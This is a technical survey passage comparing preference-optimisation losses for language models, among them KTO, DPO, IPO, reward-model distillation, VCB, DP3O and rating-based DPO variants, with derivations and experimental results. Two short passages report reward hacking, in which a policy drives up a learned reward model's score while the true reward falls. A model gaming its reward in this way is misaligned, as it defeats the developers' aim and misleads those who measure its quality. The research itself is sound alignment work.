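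Developers can also split existing pairs into one good and one bad answer, but this discards information. If both answers are correct, KTO treats the slightly worse one as bad.

KTO also has no finite target, even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of users approve of an answer and 20% disapprove. With equal weights and $z_0$ held fixed, the average loss is $0.8-0.6\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$, which is lowest when the log-ratio is infinite. DPO's loss with an 80–20 split is lowest at a finite margin. KTO limits the policy here only because its gradient shrinks as the log-ratio becomes large.

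Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. They prove that DPO's optimal policy can leave the minority's preferred answer more probable if the reference model strongly favours it, while a KTO update raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. But the proof compares DPO's end point with KTO's direction of movement, and DPO's updates, starting from the reference model, also raise the relative probability of the majority's choice. They recommend DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and concede that a value function fitted to monetary gambles is almost certainly wrong for text.

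KTO is still used for data without natural pairs. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *PIPA* (2025) offers a framework that accepts both paired and unpaired data.

### The losses side by side

Most of these methods change several parts of DPO at once. *RainbowPO* argues that fair comparisons are scarce, so it is hard to tell which changes improve the model. The table lists the parts separately. In it, $\ell$ is an answer's total log-probability and $\bar\ell$ is its average per token. "Finite target" means that the preference term stops pushing at a finite value when all labels agree.

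| Method | Loss on one example | Reference model | Pairs | Finite target | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IPO | $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, and pulls back beyond it | Not in the original; some implementations average |
| SLiC, GPO version | $\max(0,1-\beta h)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, without pulling back | No |
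| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-\ell_w+\ell_l)-\lambda\ell_{\text{sft}}$ | No | Yes, plus an answer to imitate | Yes, without pulling back | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l)-\gamma)$ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma(\text{log odds ratio})$ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| KTO | $\lambda_D[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))]$ if good, $\lambda_U[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))]$ if bad | Yes | No | No | No |

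## Distilling a reward model into the chat model

When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO has no finite target for the margin, and IPO has the same target for every pair. A reward model can supply a separate target for each pair, with a wide margin for a clear preference and a narrow one for a close call. Fisch and colleagues train the policy on such targets and call the method reward model distillation. (In machine learning, distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.)

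### The distillation loss

Take any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt, and let $h$ be the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta h\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward model's gap is the difference between the two scores, and $\beta h$ is the policy's implicit reward gap. The loss on a pair is zero when $h$ equals the reward model's gap divided by $\beta$.

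Developers first train a reward model on the preference pairs with the usual logistic loss. They then run it once over every answer in the dataset and store the scores. Finally, they train the policy much as they would with DPO, but use the gap between the two answers' scores instead of a preference label. The scores don't depend on the policy, so developers can compute them all in parallel beforehand, which is much faster than generating text. The extra model still adds time. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports that distillation took 1.54 hours on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while DPO took 0.92 hours.

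The loss uses only the reward model's scores, not the annotator's label. Suppose an annotator preferred $y_1$, but the reward model has learned from many similar pairs that annotators usually prefer answers like $y_2$, and it scores $y_1$ lower by 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$ the target for $y_1$'s margin is −5, so the policy learns the opposite of the label. DPO and IPO would both have pushed the margin up. Developers can also add unlabelled answers to the dataset. They can use a reward model much larger than the policy because they don't need it after training.

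Distilling a reward model into the chat model can help even though the reward model learns from the same labels. It can't add information, but it can filter out some of the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping preference labels. A policy trained as an implicit reward model memorised these labels completely, while an explicit reward model with the same underlying network and training settings stayed at chance. Their explanation is that the explicit model has to compress an answer into one number through a single small layer, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every token and uses the language model's far larger output layer. The result supports Azar and colleagues' argument that reward models protect RLHF by underfitting.

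### When distillation gives the same policy as RLHF

Fisch and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that a policy minimising the distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward and the same $\beta$. The theorem requires a finite reward, a reference model that gives every answer some probability, and data that covers every possible pair of answers to every prompt. It doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

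The proof starts from RLHF's optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Its margin between any two answers therefore equals the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so its distillation loss is zero on every pair. Any policy with zero loss on every pair must have these same margins. Since its probabilities must sum to 1, it is the optimal policy.

No real dataset meets the coverage condition, so, as with IPO, the loss does not constrain the probabilities of answers outside the data. Fisch and colleagues also show that, for a fixed probability of the chosen answer, the optimal probability of the rejected answer is above zero. This rules out DPO's infinite margins, but both answers' probabilities can still fall.

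### IPO as a special case

If the winner of each pair has a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of 0, the distillation loss becomes

$$(1-\beta h)^2=\beta^2\left(h-\frac1\beta\right)^2$$

This is IPO's loss with $\beta=2\tau$, apart from the constant factor $\beta^2$. Setting $\beta=\tau$ and the reward gap to 1/2 gives the same loss.

Fisch and colleagues describe distillation as a strict generalisation of IPO. This is true of the loss, but these 1s and 0s don't form a proper reward function, because an answer that wins one comparison and loses another has two different rewards, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover IPO. A real reward model gives each answer a single score, so the gaps between scores add up, and including the A–C pair in a chain of three answers no longer shrinks A's lead over C.

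Suppose a reward model finds a gap of 2 between the answers in one pair and 0.2 in another. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1:

| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Distillation's target margin | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 20 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 2 | 5 |

If both margins are 5, IPO doesn't change them, while distillation raises the margin on the clear preference and lowers it on the near-tie. But a finite target can still be extreme, since a margin of 20 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 485 million. A confident reward model combined with a small $\beta$ can therefore nearly eliminate the other answer.

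### Guarding against a wrong reward model

A poor reward model produces poor targets. To allow for this, Fisch and colleagues consider a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

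They call this objective pessimistic. Subtracting the reference model's average reward makes the reward models comparable, since each one is meaningful only up to a constant. A small set of reward models may contain no good one, while a very large set will contain, for almost any change, a reward model that penalises it, which keeps the policy close to the reference.

Each reward model $r_i$ has its own optimal policy $\pi_i$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. According to Theorem 2, the solution to the pessimistic problem is the $\pi_i$ with the smallest forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over answers from the policy, but the forward KL averages over answers from the reference model, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of those answers approaches zero. For example, if the reference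 model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, the RLHF penalty's KL divergence is 0.69 and can hardly rise further. The forward KL is 2.76 and keeps rising as the second answer's probability falls.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues add the forward KL to the distillation loss as a penalty with weight $\gamma$:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

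The penalty has the same gradient as SFT on answers sampled from the reference model. The paper shows that this loss amounts to enlarging the set $\mathcal{S}$ to include every reward model whose gaps are close to those of a model already in it. The penalty therefore makes training pessimistic even with a single reward model.

However, Theorem 2 doesn't hold for every set of reward models. Suppose the reference considers A and B equally likely, $\beta=1$, and the set contains two reward models, one that scores A at 1 and B at 0 and one that does the reverse. Any other policy does worse than the reference under one of the two models, so the pessimistic optimum is the reference itself. According to the theorem, the optimum would instead be a policy that gives one of the answers a probability of 73%. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which requires the set to contain all mixtures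 of its members. The enlarged set around a single reward model contains them, so the argument works there, but a collection of several reward models generally doesn't.

The paper tests four methods built from these pieces:

| Method | What the policy fits | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| d-DPO (distilled) | The gaps of one reward model | No |
| p-DPO (pessimistic) | The labels, with DPO's loss | Yes |
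| dp-DPO (pessimistic distilled) | The gaps of one reward model | Yes |
| e-DPO (pessimistic ensemble) | The gaps of whichever of several reward models it matches best | Yes |

e-DPO chooses the best match separately for each small batch of training examples. This is some way from preparing for the worst reward model, so the case for e-DPO rests mostly on experiments.

p-DPO has no reward model, but the penalty still gives it a finite target. In a simplified version, where the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset and the chosen answer's probability stays fixed, the best margin is $\frac1\beta\log\big(\frac\beta\gamma-1\big)$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$ that is 22. This is the formula Kruzhilov derived for DPO runs that stop once the push on the margin falls below a tolerance, with $\gamma$ in place of the tolerance. The penalty provides a constant opposing force, and the margin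 settles where DPO's shrinking push equals it. Like IPO, p-DPO then has the same target for every pair.

The penalty also addresses a fall in the probability of both answers, which a margin doesn't show. When Fisch and colleagues added it to DPO and to d-DPO, the chosen and rejected answers in the training data lost less probability, even though they computed the penalty on other answers, sampled from the reference model.

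### Summaries from a skewed set of preferences

The main experiment tests what happens when the training data misrepresent how much length matters. Fisch and colleagues first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs. They also used the oracle as the judge, so they could measure success without new human ratings. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths differed noticeably.

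They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data, with the longer summary winning in 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of pairs. Every pair kept the oracle's label, so only the selection of pairs was skewed. For e-DPO, they trained five reward models per training set, on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. They trained each policy for about five passes through the data and tried seven values of $\beta$ for the DPO variants and seven of $\tau$ for IPO.

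| Pairs won by the longer summary | Result, judged by the oracle |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO; e-DPO was generally best |
| 70% and 80% | d-DPO was best and clearly beat DPO and IPO |

DPO and IPO both improved on the SFT model at every level of skew, but IPO, despite its finite target, did not match the distilled methods. p-DPO did no better than those methods either, which suggests that the reward model contributed more than the forward KL penalty.

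The lower half of the range is harder because the data favour short summaries, while the oracle tends to score long ones higher. To see why e-DPO did well there, the team recorded which of the five reward models the policy matched best on each training example. When the training set favoured short summaries, it was usually one trained on a subset that favoured long ones. The ensemble therefore gave the policy access to targets without the bias in the policy's own training data.

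That advantage depended on knowing what the bias was. The team built the ensemble to vary in its sensitivity to length, and an ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model brought no gain. The subsets of preference pairs can also become small. If the longer summary wins only 20% of 30,000 pairs, or 6,000, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

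The choice of oracle probably also helped distillation. The description of the set-up implies that the oracle started from the same pretrained model as the reward models trained to imitate it, which should make its judgements easier to learn than human judgements. Because the same oracle labelled the data and scored the results, its bias towards longer responses counted as correct.

### A dialogue test without a planted bias

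On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which had no added skew, the differences almost disappeared. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against SFT | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against SFT | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against SFT | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

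d-DPO and DPO came out exactly level. e-DPO's lead over DPO was 2.8 points, and it would take about 5,000 prompts to distinguish a lead that small from sampling error. The test didn't include IPO, so the paper's evidence that distillation beats IPO comes entirely from the summarisation experiment.

### Value-based calibration

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, independently arrived at nearly the same loss. They start from the observation that DPO and SLiC use only the order of the answers and ignore the size of the reward gaps. Their method, value-based calibration (VCB), minimises

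$$\left(\beta h-\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s(x)}\right)^2$$

where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of several answers sampled for the same prompt. This is the distillation loss with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta s(x)$, so it corresponds to RLHF with a stronger KL penalty on prompts whose answers vary more in reward.

Mao and colleagues divide the reward gap by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards to stabilise training, because reward models use different ranges for different prompts. But dividing discards information about which prompts have a clearly better answer. With their setting of $\beta=0.05$, a gap of 2 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 gets a target margin of 20, and so does a gap of 0.2 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2. VCB can therefore amplify differences that are mostly noise in the reward model when every answer to a prompt is about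 equally good. With only two answers per prompt, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so every target has the same size, $2/\beta$, and VCB becomes IPO with labels from a reward model.

Mao and colleagues sampled 8 answers per prompt for dialogue and 16 for summaries from an SFT version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, then scored them with a much smaller reward model. The loss covers all pairs of answers to a prompt, up to 120 for summaries, and gives more weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst. They trained DPO on the same answers, ranked by the same reward model. Their comparison therefore comes closer to isolating the value of using reward gaps instead of only the ranking than the one by Fisch and colleagues, although the methods also differed in the weighting and the division by the spread.

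With GPT-4 as the judge, VCB's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two human annotators who compared a small sample of answers also preferred VCB, by 37.5% to 30.5% on dialogue and 45.5% to 28.5% on summaries. On news articles, which the summarisation models hadn't been trained on, VCB beat DPO by 54.3% to 37.8%. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 67.8% of held-out dialogue pairs and 73.3% of summary pairs, and Mao and colleagues think this difference in accuracy explains why the gain was larger on summaries. Dialogue and summarisation differ in many other ways, though, so two datasets aren't enough to establish that.

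### How much distillation helps depends on the labels

Zhang and colleagues provide an independent test of d-DPO under controlled noise. They trained Pythia 2.8B on about 4,700 dialogue prompts, with a larger Mistral model as both the source of the true preferences and the judge. They then flipped some of the labels. The figures are average win rates against the starting model and against the chosen answers in the dataset:

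| Labels flipped | DPO | d-DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

d-DPO was only about a point ahead of DPO on the original labels, but six points ahead with 30% of them flipped. At 45% the labels are close to coin tosses, so the reward model had little to learn and the advantage vanished. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the policy, has a learned preference model pick the best and worst, and trains on them as if the verdict were certain. With a good preference model it did best of all, and with a very bad one it made the policy worse than when it started.

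DP3O is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. It also starts by training a reward model, but it converts each gap into a win probability $\hat p$ and uses it as a soft label in DPO's logistic loss:

$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is DPO, and at $\alpha=0$ it has the same target margins as d-DPO. Values in between exaggerate the reward model's preferences. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target margin rises from 20 to 27.6 for a reward gap of 2, and from 2 to 12.4 for a gap of 0.2. Every tested value of $\alpha$ below 1 beat DPO.

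They also ran d-DPO on two larger models trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The scores for SFT, DPO and IPO come from Meng and colleagues' SimPO experiments rather than from new runs:

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | IPO | d-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
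| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 28.1% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 46.3% | 38.7% | 22.7% | 41.8% |

d-DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, which supplies some of the missing comparison on chat. Against DPO it won once and lost once, by about a point each time. It lost less mathematical ability than DPO but still fell below the SFT model.

A larger experiment at NVIDIA went against distillation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, write DPO, IPO and d-DPO as versions of one loss, which measures the distance between the policy's implicit reward gap and a target gap. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A 340-billion-parameter reward model scored the training answers and also judged the results, so the targets contained no errors by the judge's standard. These are win rates over the SFT model on held-out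 user prompts, with two answers per prompt:

| Model | DPO | Distillation, squared error | Distillation, KL between win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 72.1% | 78.7% |

With two answers per prompt, the squared-error version is the same loss as d-DPO. It scored seven to ten points lower than DPO even though it had perfect rewards to copy. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

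One likely reason is that squared error penalises a mistake of a given size equally whether the preference is clear or close. Suppose the reward model's gap is 5 and the policy's is 3. The squared error is 4, but the win probability only falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. If the reward model's gap is 0 and the policy's is 2, the squared error is again 4, but the win probability rises from 50% to 88%. The KL divergence between the win probabilities is about 15 times as large in the second case. Much of the training under squared error therefore goes into matching the exact size of gaps that are already decisive. Soft labels avoid this, which may be why DP3O also beat d-DPO in every test by Zhang and colleagues on Pythia.

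The clean labels in the NVIDIA experiment probably matter too. The chosen answer was the highest-scoring of several samples, and the judge agreed with every label, so treating labels as certain, as DPO does, did little harm. Distillation improved on DPO most clearly with skewed samples and flipped labels, and little or not at all on unaltered data. VCB's results fit this pattern, since its reward model was wrong on about three pairs in ten and DPO treated the model's rankings as certain.

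### When the reward model is the weak point

Sun and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the reward model. In online training with the true reward model, their KL-based method reached a win rate of 78.6% on the 8B model. With a reward model learned from the preference pairs instead, the win rate fell to 57.3%. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true reward dropped, a problem known as reward hacking. Offline distillation is less prone to this because the policy only fits scores for a fixed set of answers and doesn't search for new ones that the reward model overrates. The policy still learns any errors the reward model makes on that set.

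Other researchers have developed different forms of pessimism. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat an answer's reward as uncertain and replace it with

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over plausible values of the reward. If two reward models give an answer 2 and 0, the result is 0.95 at $\beta=10$, 0.57 at $\beta=1$ and 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$. A large $\beta$ gives almost the mean and a small one almost the worst case, so a single formula covers several earlier rules for combining reward models. The caution applies to each answer separately, whereas the pessimistic objective of Fisch and colleagues picks one least favourable reward model for the policy as a whole.

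*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses no separate reward model. It trains several DPO policies, adjusts for the arbitrary constant in each policy's implicit rewards, and then gives each answer the lowest reward that any of the policies assigns to it.

Staying close to the reference isn't always safer, though. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training increased reward hacking when reasoning models later trained online. It attributes this to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. The result is a reason for caution when more training follows distillation, although the experiment doesn't test the forward KL penalty directly.

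*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) gives the language model a second output that predicts rewards, and trains the differences between these predictions to match the reward model's. A separate term contrasts the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the reward model doesn't set a target for the margin between them.

Online distillation addresses the coverage condition in Theorem 1 because the policy generates its own training answers, so the reward model scores answers the policy is currently likely to produce. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each round of on-policy training can make the next batch more informative. They also show that distillation from noiseless rewards can learn faster than DPO, because a reward gap avoids the randomness of a single win-or-lose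 label. In their experiments, on-policy distillation beat the off-policy version and improved from round to round, while some existing methods got worse.

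## Using graded ratings instead of win-or-lose labels

Distillation trains on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses instead of the annotator's label. Several other methods keep the label and use a second signal, such as a human rating or a reward model's score, to decide how strongly to train on each pair.

### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the implicit reward gap inside DPO's loss:

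$$-\log\sigma(\beta h-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha f(s_w-s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $f$ is an increasing function, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives DPO. The Bradley–Terry model can be read as adding random noise to each answer's reward and picking the answer with the higher total. Under this reading, $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the probability that the chosen answer wins, and $\sigma(\beta h-\Delta)$ is the probability that it wins by more than $\Delta$.

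In the paper's main experiments, $f$ is the natural logarithm and $\alpha=1$. With $d$ for the score difference, the loss becomes $\log(1+d\,e^{-\beta h})$, which is DPO's loss when $d=1$. When $d<1$, the offset is negative. At the start of training, a pair with $d=0.05$ has a gradient on its margin only about a tenth as large as it would under DPO. Much of the offset's effect can therefore come from giving near-ties less weight, although the paper presents it as requiring a wider gap for strong preferences. As with SimPO's $\gamma$, the loss keeps falling after the margin passes the offset.

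Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, running each method 28 times with different values of $\beta$ and two random seeds. They selected the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. For summaries, they took the offset from human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. The offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about ten percentage points either way.

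A larger retest found smaller gains. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two Llama models on 36,299 human comparisons with three levels of preference strength. A reward model compared the answers with DPO's on 800 prompts:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, win rate over DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|
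| Amini and colleagues' offset | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Offset rising in equal steps with strength | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |

Only one of the four 95% intervals excludes a tie. Khorasani and colleagues scored much higher, 65.3% on the 8B model, by also averaging log-ratios over tokens and learning how sharply the loss should respond on each prompt. Without the learned sharpness, the figure was 56.6%. Each method had a single training seed.

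### RDPO: adding the rating to the reward

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a similar loss from the RLHF objective. Let $\hat r$ be the rating of an answer, and $g=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ the rating gap. They add the rating to the unknown reward behind the annotator's choices:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

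A small $\beta_1$ expresses strong trust in the ratings. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta+\hat r/\beta_1}$. Taking logarithms for both answers, subtracting and solving for the unknown reward gap gives $\beta h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g$. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry model yields the loss of ratings DPO (RDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g\Big)\Big]$$

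This is Amini and colleagues' loss with an offset proportional to the rating gap. It is also ordinary DPO with the reference model tilted towards highly rated answers.

If the ratings measure the same thing as the labels, the objective counts that quantity twice. With $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$ the total reward doubles, which has the same effect as halving the KL weight to 0.05. A comparison with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ therefore cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of weaker regularisation.

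### RIPO: IPO with a movable target

Viano and colleagues obtain ratings IPO (RIPO) by replacing the log-sigmoid with a parabola centred at 1/2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta h-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g-\frac12\Big)^2\Big]$$

IPO's derivation gives the same loss. Adding the rating to IPO's objective, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$, makes the optimal margin between two answers equal to the difference in their average win probabilities divided by $\beta$, plus $g/\beta_1$. Moving the rating term to the left-hand side leaves a difference between two numbers, one for each answer, which is all Proposition 3 of the IPO paper requires to replace the win probabilities with a label. So RIPO, like IPO, doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, though the ratings must give each answer a single score.

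RIPO's target for the margin is

$$h=\frac{1}{2\beta}+\frac{g}{\beta_1}$$

The first term of RIPO's target is IPO's fixed target, and the second is the distillation target when $\beta_1=\beta$. As long as the rating agrees with the label, RIPO's target is at least as high as IPO's. It is higher on clear pairs and almost the same on near-ties. A developer can lower the target on near-ties only by raising $\beta$ while holding $\beta_1$ fixed.

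### ML-RDPO: the rating as a noisy measurement

Maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO) treats the label and the rating as two separate observations of the same reward gap. The label follows the Bradley–Terry model. The rating gap is the true gap plus Gaussian noise with variance $V$, independent of the label. Multiplying the two likelihoods, taking the negative logarithm and substituting $\beta h$ for the true gap gives

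$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\frac{(g-\beta h)^2}{2V}\Big]$$

This is DPO's loss plus the distillation loss with weight $1/(2V)$. The two terms are separate, so the distillation term can be dropped for pairs without a rating. With RDPO, a model would first have to estimate the missing ratings.

For a pair with one label, the ML-RDPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap $\beta h$ equals $g+V\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $g$ is the rating gap. Viano and colleagues settled on $V=0.01$, so the label moves the implicit reward gap less than 0.01 away from the rating gap. ML-RDPO then has nearly the same targets as distillation. Their distillation baseline still did worse, perhaps partly because its learning rate was ten times lower.

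### How accurate the ratings have to be

Labels say little about the size of a large reward gap. A gap of 5 makes the better answer win 99.3% of the time and a gap of 6 makes it win 99.8%, so telling them apart takes about a thousand comparisons of the same two answers. The known error bound for DPO reflects this, with a squared error proportional to

$$E_{\text{DPO}}\propto\frac{R^2e^{4R}}{N}$$

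for $N$ pairs and a maximum reward of $R$. The exponential factor is 55 for $R=1$ and about 500 million for $R=5$.

Let $E_{\text{rat}}$ be the mean squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap over pairs like those in the data. Viano and colleagues prove that RDPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C\,\min(E_{\text{DPO}},E_{\text{rat}})}$$

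where $C$ grows when possible policies favour answers that are rare in the data. Ratings improve the bound when $E_{\text{rat}}$ is smaller than $E_{\text{DPO}}$, and otherwise RDPO keeps DPO's bound. This holds only if $\beta_1=\beta E_{\text{rat}}/E_{\text{DPO}}$, and nobody can measure either error directly, because the true reward is hidden. In practice developers have to tune $\beta_1$. The bound also suggests that imperfect ratings help most when pairs are scarce, since more pairs shrink $E_{\text{DPO}}$ but not $E_{\text{rat}}$.

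For ML-RDPO, $R^2+V$ replaces the exponential factor when the noise is small. The proof assumes that rating errors average to zero, so it does not apply when raters consistently favour long answers. Neither theorem covers RIPO.

### Results on UltraFeedback

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, to train SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The baselines were DPO, IPO, SimPO, distillation and two methods that also combine labels with ratings, RPO and MAPPO. RDPO came first on Arena-Hard with all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO came first with Mistral and Zephyr, RPO came first with Llama, and RDPO came second or third with each model.

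The labels in this dataset derive from the same GPT-4 scores as the ratings, so the two aren't independent, as ML-RDPO assumes. The results also depended heavily on the trust settings, which Viano and colleagues chose using Zephyr's win rates on AlpacaEval:

| RDPO, $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
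| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

The SFT model scored 15.1%, so a poor setting could leave the model worse than it was before preference training. The team's Zephyr results on this benchmark are probably somewhat inflated, because the team also tuned on it.

The evidence that RIPO improves on IPO is weak. Viano and colleagues conclude that RDPO and ML-RDPO outperform IPO, but they don't conclude this about RIPO, which did worse than RDPO on average across the three larger models. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama, plain IPO was one of the strongest baselines. RIPO did best on SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, where it and RPO beat all the other methods. On the larger models, IPO ran with averaged log-ratios, $\beta=0.8$ and a learning rate ten times lower than most methods used, so even a clear difference between RIPO and IPO could not be attributed to the ratings alone.

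### Wrong and noisy ratings

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs and trained Llama with RDPO. As the share of swaps rose, performance fell quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$. Adding Gaussian noise to the ratings gave a similar result on all three models. The two settings performed about equally when there was little noise, and $\beta_1=1/10$ did better when there was a lot.

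The losses explain part of this. Suppose a swap turns a rating gap of 2 into −2, with $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$. RDPO's initial push on the margin falls from 0.088 to 0.012 but still favours the chosen answer. At $\beta_1=1/40$, the push on the swapped pair is practically zero, so the label has almost no effect. RIPO's target instead drops from 25 to −15, so training makes the rejected answer more probable relative to the chosen one. The swap tests didn't include RIPO.

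Random rating errors are a smaller problem for RIPO than reversed ratings because they can average out over similar pairs, as contradictory labels can under IPO. ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral when only half the pairs had ratings.

### Margin-adaptive DPO

Instead of moving a target, Rho changes the weight of each pair. Margin-adaptive DPO first trains a reward model, then multiplies DPO's loss by a weight that depends on $m$, the reward model's gap between the chosen and rejected answers:

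$$-w(m)\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad w(m)=\frac{\sigma\big(c(|m|)\,m\big)}{\sigma(m)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold and below 1 for larger ones. If the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one by more than the threshold, the method sets $w$ to 1, because the formula would otherwise give very large weights to probable labelling errors.

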